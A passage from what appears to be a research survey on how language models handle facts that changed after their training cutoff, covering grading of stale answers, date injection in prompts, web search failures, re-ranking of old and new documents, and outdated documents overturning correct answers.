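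The grader then only needs to read the reply and record the name or status the model gave, the date attached to it, and whether there was a warning. A simple program can compare these with the history. Shah and colleagues used such a program as a baseline, and with a correct record it caught every fault and raised no false alarms. Because the parts are recorded separately, nobody has to decide in advance whether "As of June 2026, the prime minister was Adams" is a true statement or a hedged wrong answer. Anyone can score the same data either way afterwards.

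Grading seems to be more reliable when a question has a definite answer. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, a legal expert independently scored 192 of the models' answers. The expert agreed most with the model grader on amendments passed after the cutoffs, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues had three people judge 60 replies against OpenAI's statements, kappa between pairs of people ranged from -0.02 to 0.23. They attribute the low values to most replies having complied, which lowers kappa. Compliance with statements about style and attitude is probably also harder to judge than whether a law has changed.

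Each item soon goes out of date. For models trained on data from after December 2024, the zenocutuzumab question tests recall rather than how they handle their cutoff. Testing GPT-6 Astra would require questions about changes after April 2026. A test also needs far more than three items. Even with 100 questions, if a model gives stale answers to 30% of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

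### Should a factual error count as a violation?

One reader of the constitution audit asked the researchers to score fabricated facts separately, arguing that they are failures of capability, not of alignment (how well a model's aims match what its developer intended). The case is even stronger for stale answers, because a model without search has no way to learn that Brown is prime minister, while a model that invents a statistic could have declined to give one.

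Combining the two can also make a compliance score misleading. A developer could raise the score by releasing a model with a later cutoff, even if it was no more honest than the last one. An unchanged model would also lose points from month to month as governments fell and the FDA approved drugs. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan's essay for the research organisation GovAI, similarly notes that a low score might reflect the inherent difficulty of instilling a behaviour rather than too little effort by the developer.

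Developers themselves wrote the rules that require accurate answers. OpenAI requires correct facts and makes no exception for old training data. The October 2025 edition of its specification also lists avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, alongside controlling side effects and staying within bounds. A compliance test that left out factual errors would cover only part of what OpenAI published. It would also hide those errors from the people they affect, such as a patient who never hears about an approved drug.

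A developer can meet both concerns by publishing all the scores separately. Chan proposes reporting results for each behaviour and its parts, with "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty" as examples. OpenAI's code already does part of this. It reports a score for each main section of the Model Spec, and a tester can run only the section on avoiding errors.

Tests should score factual accuracy and expressions of uncertainty separately, because a single category for factual errors would mix unavoidable errors with missing warnings that better training could fix. Every stale answer should count against the accuracy score. The uncertainty score should count only the stale answers that the model had reason to hedge but didn't.

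Chan warns that pressure to publish good scores could lead developers to make difficult rules vague or remove them. The rule that all factual claims be correct is an obvious candidate, and removing it would raise the compliance score without making answers more accurate.

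## Experiments on telling the model the date

The proposed test item about zenocutuzumab compares a model's answers with and without today's date. Researchers have run several similar experiments, though mostly on facts the model had already learned. Developers have also published some of the text they insert into prompts.

### What developers put in the message

Anthropic's software inserts the current date and time into its system messages. The table compares the messages in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026), its page for Claude Opus 5, and its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

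| Model | Date of the message | Stated cutoff | Age of knowledge on that date | News written into the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 November 2026 | End of January 2025 | 21 months | Result of the 2024 US election; suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 November 2026 | End of May 2026 | 5 months | The same suspension |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | End of June 2026 | 2 months | None |

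All three messages also include instructions for using the two dates. If a user asks about a current officeholder, the model should give its most recent information, add that this may have changed, and mention web search. It should neither confirm nor deny later events that it can't check. A model that followed this last instruction would not have told *Wired* that the raid on Caracas never happened.

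The instruction about officeholders is cautious. By the earlier calculation, hedging about a prime minister two months after the cutoff is worthwhile only if the penalties for wrong answers are about ten times the original ones. The instruction also applies whatever the date is, so if Claude hedges well in Anthropic's apps, the reason may be the instruction rather than the date.

Anthropic's updates to these messages do not apply to its API, but some API users get a date without asking for one. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-5.1 could give the current date even when the user had not supplied it, because OpenAI adds the date on its own servers. Downloaded models can get one too. Many come with a chat template, which converts a conversation into the format the model saw in training. The templates of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss insert the current date,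 and the person running the model may never see that line.

### Facts written into the message

The election note for Haiku 4.5 states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in November 2024 and is the current president, inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Both events happened before the model's stated cutoff, so in principle the model should not need the note.

Willison explains that a later model, Claude 4.6, had the same note because it denied that Trump was president. The denial resulted from its knowledge cutoff combined with its having learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the note for Claude 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026 and so learned from a year of news about Trump's second term.

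One of the two notes for Haiku 4.5, about the suspended models, warns that things may have changed. The other, about the election, simply calls Trump "the current president", which will be wrong if somebody else takes office and Anthropic leaves the note in place. Somebody still has to keep a fact current when it is in the system message, but editing the message is much cheaper than retraining the model.

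Anthropic also has to choose which facts to include. It gives Haiku 4.5 the names of Anthropic's newest models, since users often ask about them, but not the winner of the election in Portugal.

### Changing the year a model assumes

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how thoroughly a date changes a model's assumptions. They measured the year a model states when asked and the year implied by its choice of verb tense, and tried to move both to a new target year.

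In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on examples with the system message "The current year is 2023". (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.) They then tested the model with 2023 replaced by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250, and ran the same test on a version without the fine-tuning.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned eight copies of the model on data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. Finally, they used weight editing, which directly changes selected parameters to replace one learned association with another. They made one set of edits for the stated year and another for verb tense.

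| Method | Stated year matched the target | Verb-tense year matched the target |
|---|---|---|
| System message, after special training | 94.6% of 351 years | 1.7% |
| System message, without special training | 50.7% of 351 years | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Editing for the stated year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Editing for verb tense | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that changing the year in the system message hardly affected verb tense, which always implied a present between 2019 and 2030. Fine-tuning worked only for nearby years. The tense implied 2040 when the target was 2041, but 2022 when the target was 2223. Edits for verb tense brought the implied year within six years of every target, but the edited models still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked the year.

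The first two rows show that a model is much better at using a date in the system message if its developer trained it with one there. Without that training, OLMo 2 was off by almost seven years on average.

OLMo 2 1B is small by current standards, and some larger models did better. When the researchers gave nine other models a year in the system message, Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and used a matching verb tense for 53% of the targets. But size alone was not enough. Qwen3.5-9B also stated every year correctly but used a matching tense for only 1% of the targets, while Gemma 3 27B stated the right year 30% of the time and used a matching tense for 26%.

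For most questions this split probably matters little. A model that writes "in 2025 there will be" in December 2026 makes an odd mistake, but readers can spot it. To decide whether to hedge about who is prime minister, the model only has to subtract its cutoff from the stated date, and to decide whether to search it may need even less. But a model may not use the right year even when it has it, so experiments that examine the model's answers are more useful.

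### When the model has learned both answers

A model may have learned both an old fact and the one that replaced it. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested this with 8,746 changes of officeholder between 2010 and 2024, including heads of state, company chiefs and head coaches. They asked four base models a "Who is" question about each post, then repeated it with "As of" and a date from the newer person's time in office. Each time, they compared the probabilities of the old and new officeholders' names.

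The researchers first set aside the changes for which a model could not produce the newer name even with a date. In 4% to 10% of the remaining cases, the models preferred the older name but switched to the newer one when the question included a date. In a comparison of remedies, a one-line date prefix recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases. That rate is partly a result of the design, because the researchers had selected cases in which a date helped.

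They also copied a model's internal state at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one. At the most effective layer, this changed the preferred name in 72% to 85% of cases. The model had evidently stored the newer name but favored the older one when the question gave no date.

These were base models with at most 8 billion parameters. The best evidence on current assistants comes from Vietnam, which on 1 July 2025 merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. The commune of Hòa Hiệp, for instance, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province places like this are in.

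Twenty models counted as having information about the reorganisation because they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. With a plain question, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "As of" and a recent month to the question raised that share to 100% for six of the 20, while Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored even lower with the date, at 14%, but that score is misleading because 72% of its answers named the old province first and then explained that the new one had replaced it. The share of its answers that gave only the old province fell from 92% to 10%, which is a large improvement for a user who reads to the end.

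A model can give a stale answer about a change it has learned about. More training data does not necessarily fix this, but telling the model the date sometimes does. However, a question that mentions an abolished district arguably invites an answer based on the old map. To test this, the researchers asked some models about places by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then mostly gave the new province first, which suggests that their earlier answers had followed the wording of the question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

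### In the system message or in the question

Date injection normally puts the date in the system message. Phan and Nguyen compared that with other positions. They asked about 80 places without naming the old province in the question, and ran many of the models both with and without reasoning before the reply. The table shows the share of answers that gave only the old province.

| Where the date appeared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
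|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| System message ("Today is ...") | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| Start of the question ("As of ...") | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |
| Earlier message or result from a date tool | 69–99% | 29% for GPT-6-Luna, when told to use the tool |

When the models answered without reasoning, most answers were stale even with today's date in the system message. Replacing that date with an "As of" date in the question cut GPT-6's rate of stale answers by 74 percentage points. Position seems to matter more than wording, because moving the "Today is" sentence into the question also helped six of the eight models, while an "As of" instruction in the system message helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra slightly worse. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a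 date in the system message sets the present date, whereas a date in the question limits what the question is about.

Giving the models a tool for getting the date had even less effect. When the researchers offered it to six models without telling them to use it, five never did. GPT-6-Luna used it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time.

The system message in this experiment contained much less than Anthropic's: one sentence about being a helpful assistant and one giving the date, with no cutoff and no advice about old information. A fuller message may work better. The chat template for Muse-Glimmer, a downloadable Meta model, includes both the model's cutoff and today's date. When the question also named the old province, the model gave the new one 55% of the time with that text and 9% of the time without it.

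Other studies have found smaller effects. Phan and Nguyen found that a prefix with the date and cutoff brought mostly small gains on WikiRecentChanges, a test of facts that changed in 2025. The placement results also come from one reform in one language, and the researchers behind them ran this comparison after seeing their main results. But when they repeated part of it with 300 places and six models, a date in the question again reduced stale answers for every model.

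An operator could have software add "As of December 2026" to each user's question, but the date can make a model answer as if something had changed when nothing had. With the date added, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to name a neighbouring province for places whose province had not changed, and their accuracy on those places fell by 18 to 28 points.

None of these experiments shows whether telling a model the date makes it hedge about changes after its cutoff. Hossain and colleagues compared two names. Phan and Nguyen told the models to reply with the name only and not to explain, which leaves little room for a warning. This gap is serious because a model without search can do no better than hedge about a fact that changed after its cutoff.

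### Scores on questions that have nothing to do with dates

Telling a model the date also affects its performance on questions whose answers do not depend on the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models on standard questions, putting each date in 2024 in the system message and changing nothing else. Between a model's best and worst dates, scores differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on programming and 14 on school mathematics. GPT-5.1's score on a hard science test varied by up to 4 points within one week.

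These differences are between the best and worst of 366 dates, so they exaggerate what a user would notice from one day to the next. For Llama 3.1 8B on a general knowledge test, the standard deviation across dates was under 1% of the average score, about the same as when the researchers reworded the rest of the system message. No date was consistently good or bad. Across two models on the same test, a date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

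The experiment compares prompts with different dates, not prompts with and without a date, so it does not show that telling a model the date makes it less accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise testers to remove the date where possible, or to use one fixed date and report it. That makes sense for comparing models on mathematics, but a hospital's assistant should keep the date, and a test of outdated answers should state which date it used.

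### Wrong and conflicting dates

A wrong date can do more harm than no date. When Phan and Nguyen told models in the system message that it was 1 January 2025, six months before the reform, every model gave only the old province in at least 80% of its answers. Without a date, most models gave only the old province about as often, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 6% of its answers. An operator who puts a date in the system message and forgets to update it could therefore make a current model give outdated answers.

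The stated cutoff can be wrong too. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, attributed this to its system message, and declined to "state reliably" facts from after that month. OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. Another participant reproduced the problem, and a third had got news up to June 2025 from the model without a web search.

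These are user reports, and nobody in the thread had seen the message. Models often place their own cutoff too early, so GPT-5.4 might have made the same mistake on its own. But if OpenAI did supply the wrong month, the model would have had good reason to doubt 14 months of knowledge that it had. In March 2026, the month in this version's name, its information was about six months old. On the original scoring scale, it could have named a prime minister without hedging. Told that its cutoff was June 2024, it would estimate a 66% chance that the name was still right, and hedge.

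This error leads to too much caution. A stated cutoff that was too late would be worse, because the model could label information from 2024 "As of August 2025".

A date that a developer gives a model can also conflict with one already in its prompt. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes an appointment-scheduling agent that needs the same date in every test. The developer instructed four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026 and asked them for the date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave 6 February. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February and wrote that the instruction conflicted with the date in its system message, which it followed instead.

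Each model seems to have answered only once, so the result may not be stable. GPT-5 mini's choice is understandable because OpenAI's own text normally outranks a developer's, but the two lines need not conflict. A model can treat 12 February as the real date and still role-play that it is the 6th. A six-day error makes no difference to a hedged answer about who is prime minister, but it can put an appointment on the wrong day.

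Phan and Nguyen faced a further complication because they reached several models through a reseller, a company that passes requests on to other providers. They asked GPT-5.5 for the date seven times without supplying it, and it answered correctly every time, while four other models on the same service failed to give the correct date. Even with the date, GPT-5.5 gave only the old province whenever the question itself contained no date.

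Users of Anthropic's apps can switch models partway through a conversation, so one conversation can contain two cutoffs. Anthropic therefore warns Claude that an earlier message with a different cutoff may still be accurate.

### What a date cannot supply

In the Vietnamese experiment, giving the date helped models that had already learned about the reform but did almost nothing for the others. Phan and Nguyen ran 26 models on machines they owned or rented, and 25 of these had not learned about the reform. Those 25 named only the new province in at most 5% of their answers, whether the question was plain, included a date or mentioned the reform.

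When told the date, three larger models that had not learned of the reform gave the new province in 1% to 8% of their answers. A vague mention of the reorganisation in the question helped one of them, MiniMax-M3, more than the date did. Its share of answers giving the new province rose from 0% to 43%, apparently because it guessed which neighbour a province had merged with.

The same limit applies to the example of Prime Minister Adams. Telling the model the date gives it a reason to write "As of June 2026", but it has to get the name Brown from another source.

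## Experiments on letting the model search

A model can learn from a web search that Brown is now prime minister, but only if several steps go right. The table shows these steps for the question "Who is the prime minister?"

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model recognises that the answer may have changed | It answers "Adams" from memory |
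| Wording the query | It searches for the current prime minister | It searches for "Prime Minister Adams" |
| Ranking the results | Pages from after September come first | A long profile of Adams from June comes first |
| Judging the pages | The model checks whether the profile still applies | It treats the profile as current |
| Writing the answer | The model replaces "Adams" with "Brown" | It keeps its old answer, or drops a correct one because of an old page |

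### How much search helps

In 2023, Vu and colleagues introduced FreshQA, an early benchmark of questions whose answers change. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks like it mostly grade the final answer, so they do not isolate the ranking step. More recent studies look at the steps separately.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) used 288 questions of the form "Who is the current CEO of Company X?", all with answers that had changed after the models' cutoffs. For a revised version of the study, Kale tested four models in August 2026 and let each search up to twice per question. The last column of the table shows a different set-up, where software always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

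| Model | Questions it searched for | Correct with its own search tool | Correct with the fixed Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 66% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 61% | 85% |

When the models did not search, they got every question wrong. Search helped a lot, but it still left 29% to 39% of the answers wrong. The Google results show that most of the questions were answerable. Always searching explains only part of the difference, since GPT-5's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points although it had skipped the search for only 8% of questions. The search engines also differed, so the comparison does not show which other change mattered most.

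Annotators sorted a sample of the failed searches by cause. Combining their results with the figures above gives a rough estimate of what happened to all 288 questions. The estimate excludes GPT-5 because its published shares add up to 107%.

| Model | Correct | Did not search | Poor query | Poor or outdated source | Misused a good source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 13% | 9% | 9% | 2% |
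| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 6% | 12% | 11% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 9% | 12% | 14% | 4% |

Most of the errors happened before the model had a good page to read.

Search also made the models overconfident. On a separate set of 783 questions about facts from before their cutoffs, search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 52% to 85%, but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 10 to 27 percentage points. A model with a search tool may therefore be less likely to hedge when it is wrong.

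### Deciding to search

Most products let the model decide when to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation, explains that Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. An operator can use the system message to make Claude search more or less readily, but Claude still has to recognise that a question is about something that changes.

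In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested this decision with 200 questions based on news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 general knowledge questions. All were multiple choice, with "Not enough information to answer" as an option. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general knowledge questions. Search raised accuracy on the news questions from 37% to 83% for GPT-5 mini and from 24% to 83% for Grok 4 Fast.

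These models decided whether to search partly based on the question's wording. They searched 98–99% of the time when a news question contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", and 77–82% of the time when it didn't. Mistral Small searched 34% of the time with a clue and 2% without one. "Who is the prime minister?" has no such clue, although its present tense shows that the user wants the current officeholder.

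Mistral Small also shows that a model can decline to answer instead of searching. It searched for only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. For 90 of the other 152, it chose "Not enough information". OpenAI ranks that above a wrong answer, but a model with a search tool could usually have found the right answer.

The study has several weaknesses. The software recorded a search for every one of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, whether or not it had searched, and the records for Claude 3.5 Haiku are also unreliable. Four of the five models were told to search only for current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini was not. Some questions were easy to guess, since models that answered without searching were right 69–79% of the time. Many questions were about new events, so a model that hadn't learned of them would have no outdated answer to give.

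Models also differ greatly in how often they search on ordinary requests. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

The researchers then swapped the search instructions that OpenAI gives o4-mini and GPT-5.3-chat. o4-mini searched on 478 prompts with GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, down from 634 with its own, and GPT-5.3-chat searched on 169 with o4-mini's instructions, up from 140. An operator can influence whether a model searches, but the choice of model mattered more.

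Searching more often did not reliably improve the answers. For the prompts that led GPT-5.3-chat to search, model graders scored the accuracy of its answers at 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 without. They scored Claude slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41). The study used older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, for much of its grading, and these could mark a correct but recent fact as an error.

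### Wording the query for the right year

A model rarely searches for the user's exact words. Amani and colleagues also collected logs of real conversations donated by 613 users, and found that models usually shorten a long prompt to a search query of fewer than 15 words. This can remove a year or a word like "current". When the models searched repeatedly, their later queries were more specific about dates, places and names.

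In one of Kale's examples, a model had to name the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO" without the date and answered Renata Avila, the name on the foundation's Wikipedia page. The correct answer was Pavel Richter. The model's answer was too recent. Copilot may have made the opposite mistake when it was asked about the pope and cited the article about Francis.

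A second search did not always fix a bad first one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76% of the questions about recent changes correctly when it searched once, but only 27% when it searched twice. Models are more likely to search again when a question is difficult, so this doesn't show that a second search does harm.

Some search tools also accept a range of publication dates. Models in chat-ui, Hugging Face's software for running chatbots, filled in that range with old dates from their training until developers fixed the fault in early 2026. chat-ui's *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters* attributes the fault to an instruction to "use actual year for past events, not today's year", which models interpreted as a ban on using the current year.

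This kind of mistake is especially damaging because a search restricted to pages from before September 2026 cannot return a report that Brown has taken over, however good the ranking is. The developers now give the model today's date in the format the tool needs and tell it to end the range on that date. Date injection can therefore help even a model that would never hedge, by helping it search the right period.

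### Ranking old and new pages

Search systems often convert the question and each document into lists of numbers, then look for the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. This works well for finding the right subject but poorly for finding the right version. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so the system can't identify the one in force.

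Many systems then use a re-ranker, a model that puts the most useful documents first. An and colleagues tested 19 re-rankers on 7,316 questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one current passage from Wikipedia and 50 wrong ones. Some were outdated, and others came from the current page but did not contain the answer. Every passage had a date attached.

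The main score averages one divided by the correct passage's rank, so a re-ranker that always put that passage first would score 1, and one that always put it second would score 0.5. When the questions included words such as "most recent", scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Of the wrong passages ranked above the correct one, 84–98% were outdated.

That last figure partly depends on the mix of passages. If most of the 50 wrong passages were outdated, even a random order would produce a high percentage. The scores are clearer evidence of a problem, because the re-rankers often put the current passage below others even though the dates were in the text.

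The best-scoring re-ranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when only the question's tense showed that the user wanted current information. Some other re-rankers did slightly better on those questions, so the drop is not a general rule. The Qwen model still put the current passage in the top five for at least 84% of questions, so a model that reads several results will often see the current page but may read outdated ones first.

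This can happen even with a good query. In another of Kale's examples, a model asked to name the president of Mozambique in 1996 searched for "Mozambique president in 1996". It answered Samora Machel, citing a 1975 *New York Times* article that was accurate when it appeared but 21 years too old to answer the question. The correct answer was Joaquim Chissano.

### When one old document overturns a right answer

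A search may return a page that contradicts what a model learned in training. Researchers have studied such conflicts since at least 2021, often by changing names in documents or writing false evidence. Ahmed and colleagues instead used recommendations that were once correct, to test whether a model that had already learned the current answer would still give it.

They collected 317 reversals from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that judges should usually defer to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

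The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only the ones the model answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with one outdated document and counted how many answers were no longer correct. This separates the harm done by the document from mistakes the model would have made anyway. The table shows the results in medicine for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

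| What the model received | Llama answers overturned | Qwen answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The old document and its year | 30% | 37% |
| The same, with an instruction to follow the document if it conflicts with prior knowledge | 66% | 75% |

In this experiment, the instruction led each model to give 19 more wrong answers and corrected none. An operator could still have a reason to write it. A hospital, for example, might tell its assistant to follow the hospital's own documents so that the assistant doesn't invent a dose. If one of those documents is out of date, the same instruction makes the assistant less accurate.

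The researchers repeated the test in all four fields, with the instruction and a label that called the old document the "most current".

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant to outdated documents, and neither was the newer GPT-5.5. It answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of those answers. It did better in the other fields, losing 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

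The models also followed up-to-date documents. When six models received the current medical document with the same instruction, each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions. With the document, they correctly answered 97–100% of the questions they had previously got wrong. Retrieval is useful because models follow documents, but this becomes a problem when a document no longer applies.

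A model may also still follow a document that it labels outdated. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the two small models whether each medical document was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labeled all 87 outdated documents superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. It had answered 53 of the questions correctly without a document. When told to follow the outdated document, it no longer answered 35 of those 53 correctly.

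### What the stale-document results do not measure

In the experiment, the model always received an outdated document and nothing to contradict it. A real search usually returns several pages, and some of them may be current, so these percentages don't show how often search makes a chatbot give a wrong answer.

Kale's questions about older facts give a more realistic idea of the risk. In 237 cases where GPT-5 could already answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer after searching in 22, or 9%. The rate for the other three models was 11–14%. Outdated pages caused only some of these errors. Search also corrected 309 of GPT-5's wrong answers, far more than the 22 it introduced.

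The documents in the stale-document experiment were also artificial. Ahmed and colleagues took the recommendations from official sources but reduced each to a single line with a year. A real guideline has a publisher, a list of references and perhaps a notice that a new edition exists. These details could help a model recognise that a document is old, but a long and authoritative text could be more persuasive than one line.

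Most of the detailed results come from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. GPT-5.5's medical result shows that newer models can have the problem too, but not how current models would behave with several real pages. The researchers caution that their analyses of the models' internal workings may not apply to free conversation or to products in use.

The grading is a smaller concern. The model grader's labels matched human labels on 92.5% of 200 sampled answers. Unclear answers counted as overturned, but most of the small models' failed medical answers did state the old recommendation.

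### The same document on two dates

In the main experiment, the current and outdated documents gave different advice. To test whether models use dates to judge a document, Ahmed and colleagues selected 50 reversals for which official sources record when the old advice ended. They showed the model the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked.

Suppose a 2015 guideline recommends treatment A, and a new guideline replaces it with treatment B in 2020. The right answer is A if the question is dated 2018 and B if it is dated 2022. The researchers measured how often the model gave the old answer to questions dated before the change, then subtracted how often it did so for questions dated after. A model that always switched would score 100 points, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

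In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |

With the dates alone, the two large models switched answers for only 6 or 7 of the 50 reversals. When the prompt stated when the advice ended, they switched for at least 47. The small models improved much less.

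The low scores with dates alone partly reflect missing information. From the years 2015 and 2022, a model can work out that the guideline is seven years old, but it can't tell that a new one replaced it unless it has learned about the replacement. The other two versions supply that fact, so the model only has to compare two dates, which is much easier.

Another experiment also suggests that the large models can use this information when they have it. The researchers took reversals where a model already switched answers, and copied its internal state at the question's date from the "still valid" prompt into the "outdated" one. This transferred almost all of the model's preference for the old answer. Copying the state at the document's date had almost no effect. Some of the same components also helped the models compare ordinary numbers, so they don't seem to be specific to outdated information.

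In practice, it is hard to find out when a document stopped applying. A 2015 guideline can't include the date of its replacement, because nobody knows that date when the guideline is written. The date is usually in the newer guideline or in an official index. Search tools typically provide less information. For example, the results that Anthropic's tool returns to Claude include the date when a site was last updated, but no field for whether its advice is still in force. A site updated last week may still contain a paragraph from 2015.

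An organisation that controls its own documents can use software to track which ones have been replaced. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a system called VersionRAG, which records how documents change from one version to the next. It answered 90% of questions correctly on a test about document versions, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. A hospital could keep such a record for its own protocols, but nobody keeps one for the whole web.

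### Ranking newer documents higher

A cheaper remedy is to favour recent documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that scored each document with this formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier advice

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. For example, if the collection covers 2000 to 2025, a document from 2024 has a recency of 0.96 and one from 2019 has 0.76, which gives the newer one a lead of 0.10 points. The older one still ranks first if its similarity is more than 0.20 higher.

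For each question, the collection held one current document and two outdated ones. The table shows the error rates when all the dates were correct.

| Field and model | Ordinary ranking | With recency |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 54% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 56% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

The error rate fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, though the smallest drop was not statistically significant. More than half of the answers were still wrong or unclear, so this re-ranker was at best a partial solution.

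The re-ranker also depended on correct dates. When the documents had no dates, its effect ranged from a 4-point improvement to a 1-point decline. When the dates were wrong, it never put the current document first, which was worse than ignoring dates. Wrong dates are a realistic danger on the web, where a copied article may have the date of the copy.

Favouring new documents can also worsen results when the answer has not changed. An and colleagues tested TempRALM, a method that adds a score for recency. It raised the ranking score for changing facts from 0.62 to 0.78 but cut it for stable facts from 0.61 to 0.40. The researchers had given the documents about stable facts random dates, which probably exaggerated the drop. The risk remains with real dates, though, because the best account of a 1969 event may be decades old.

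Better instructions avoided most of this loss. The researchers had software repeatedly rewrite the instructions for Qwen3-Reranker-8B and keep the versions that worked best. One version scored 0.79 on changing facts and 0.59 on stable ones. Another scored 0.69 and 0.62, better than the original instructions on both. FreshPrompt, from the same team as FreshQA, did not help in this role and scored 0.58 on changing facts.

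### From the latest Olympics to Tokyo

In one of Kale's examples, the model found a page with the right answer but still answered incorrectly. When asked "Where was the latest Summer Olympic Games held?", it answered Tokyo, the previous host, instead of Paris, which hosted the Games in 2024.

The model correctly decided to search, but its query, "Summer Olympics host cities", left out the word "latest". The search led to Wikipedia's list of host cities instead of a page about the most recent Games, which made the task harder. The list included Paris, though, so the model could still have avoided the error.

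The model made the mistake when it used the list to write its answer. The list was already up to date, so favouring newer pages would not have helped. Such a list also includes cities that will host future Games, so the model had to compare each year with today's date and choose the most recent Games that had already taken place, rather than take the last entry.

Kale classifies this as a failure to use the evidence but does not identify why the model chose Tokyo. The model may have relied on an answer it learned in training, or it may have assumed an earlier date. If it assumed the year was 2023, it would take Paris to be a future host and Tokyo to be the correct answer, even with the right page in its context.

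The model would have answered correctly if it had checked the list against today's date. An operator could make this check more likely by putting the date in the user's question and asking the model to name the year of the Games along with the city. "Tokyo, which hosted the 2020 Games" would at least have shown the user that the answer might be out of date.
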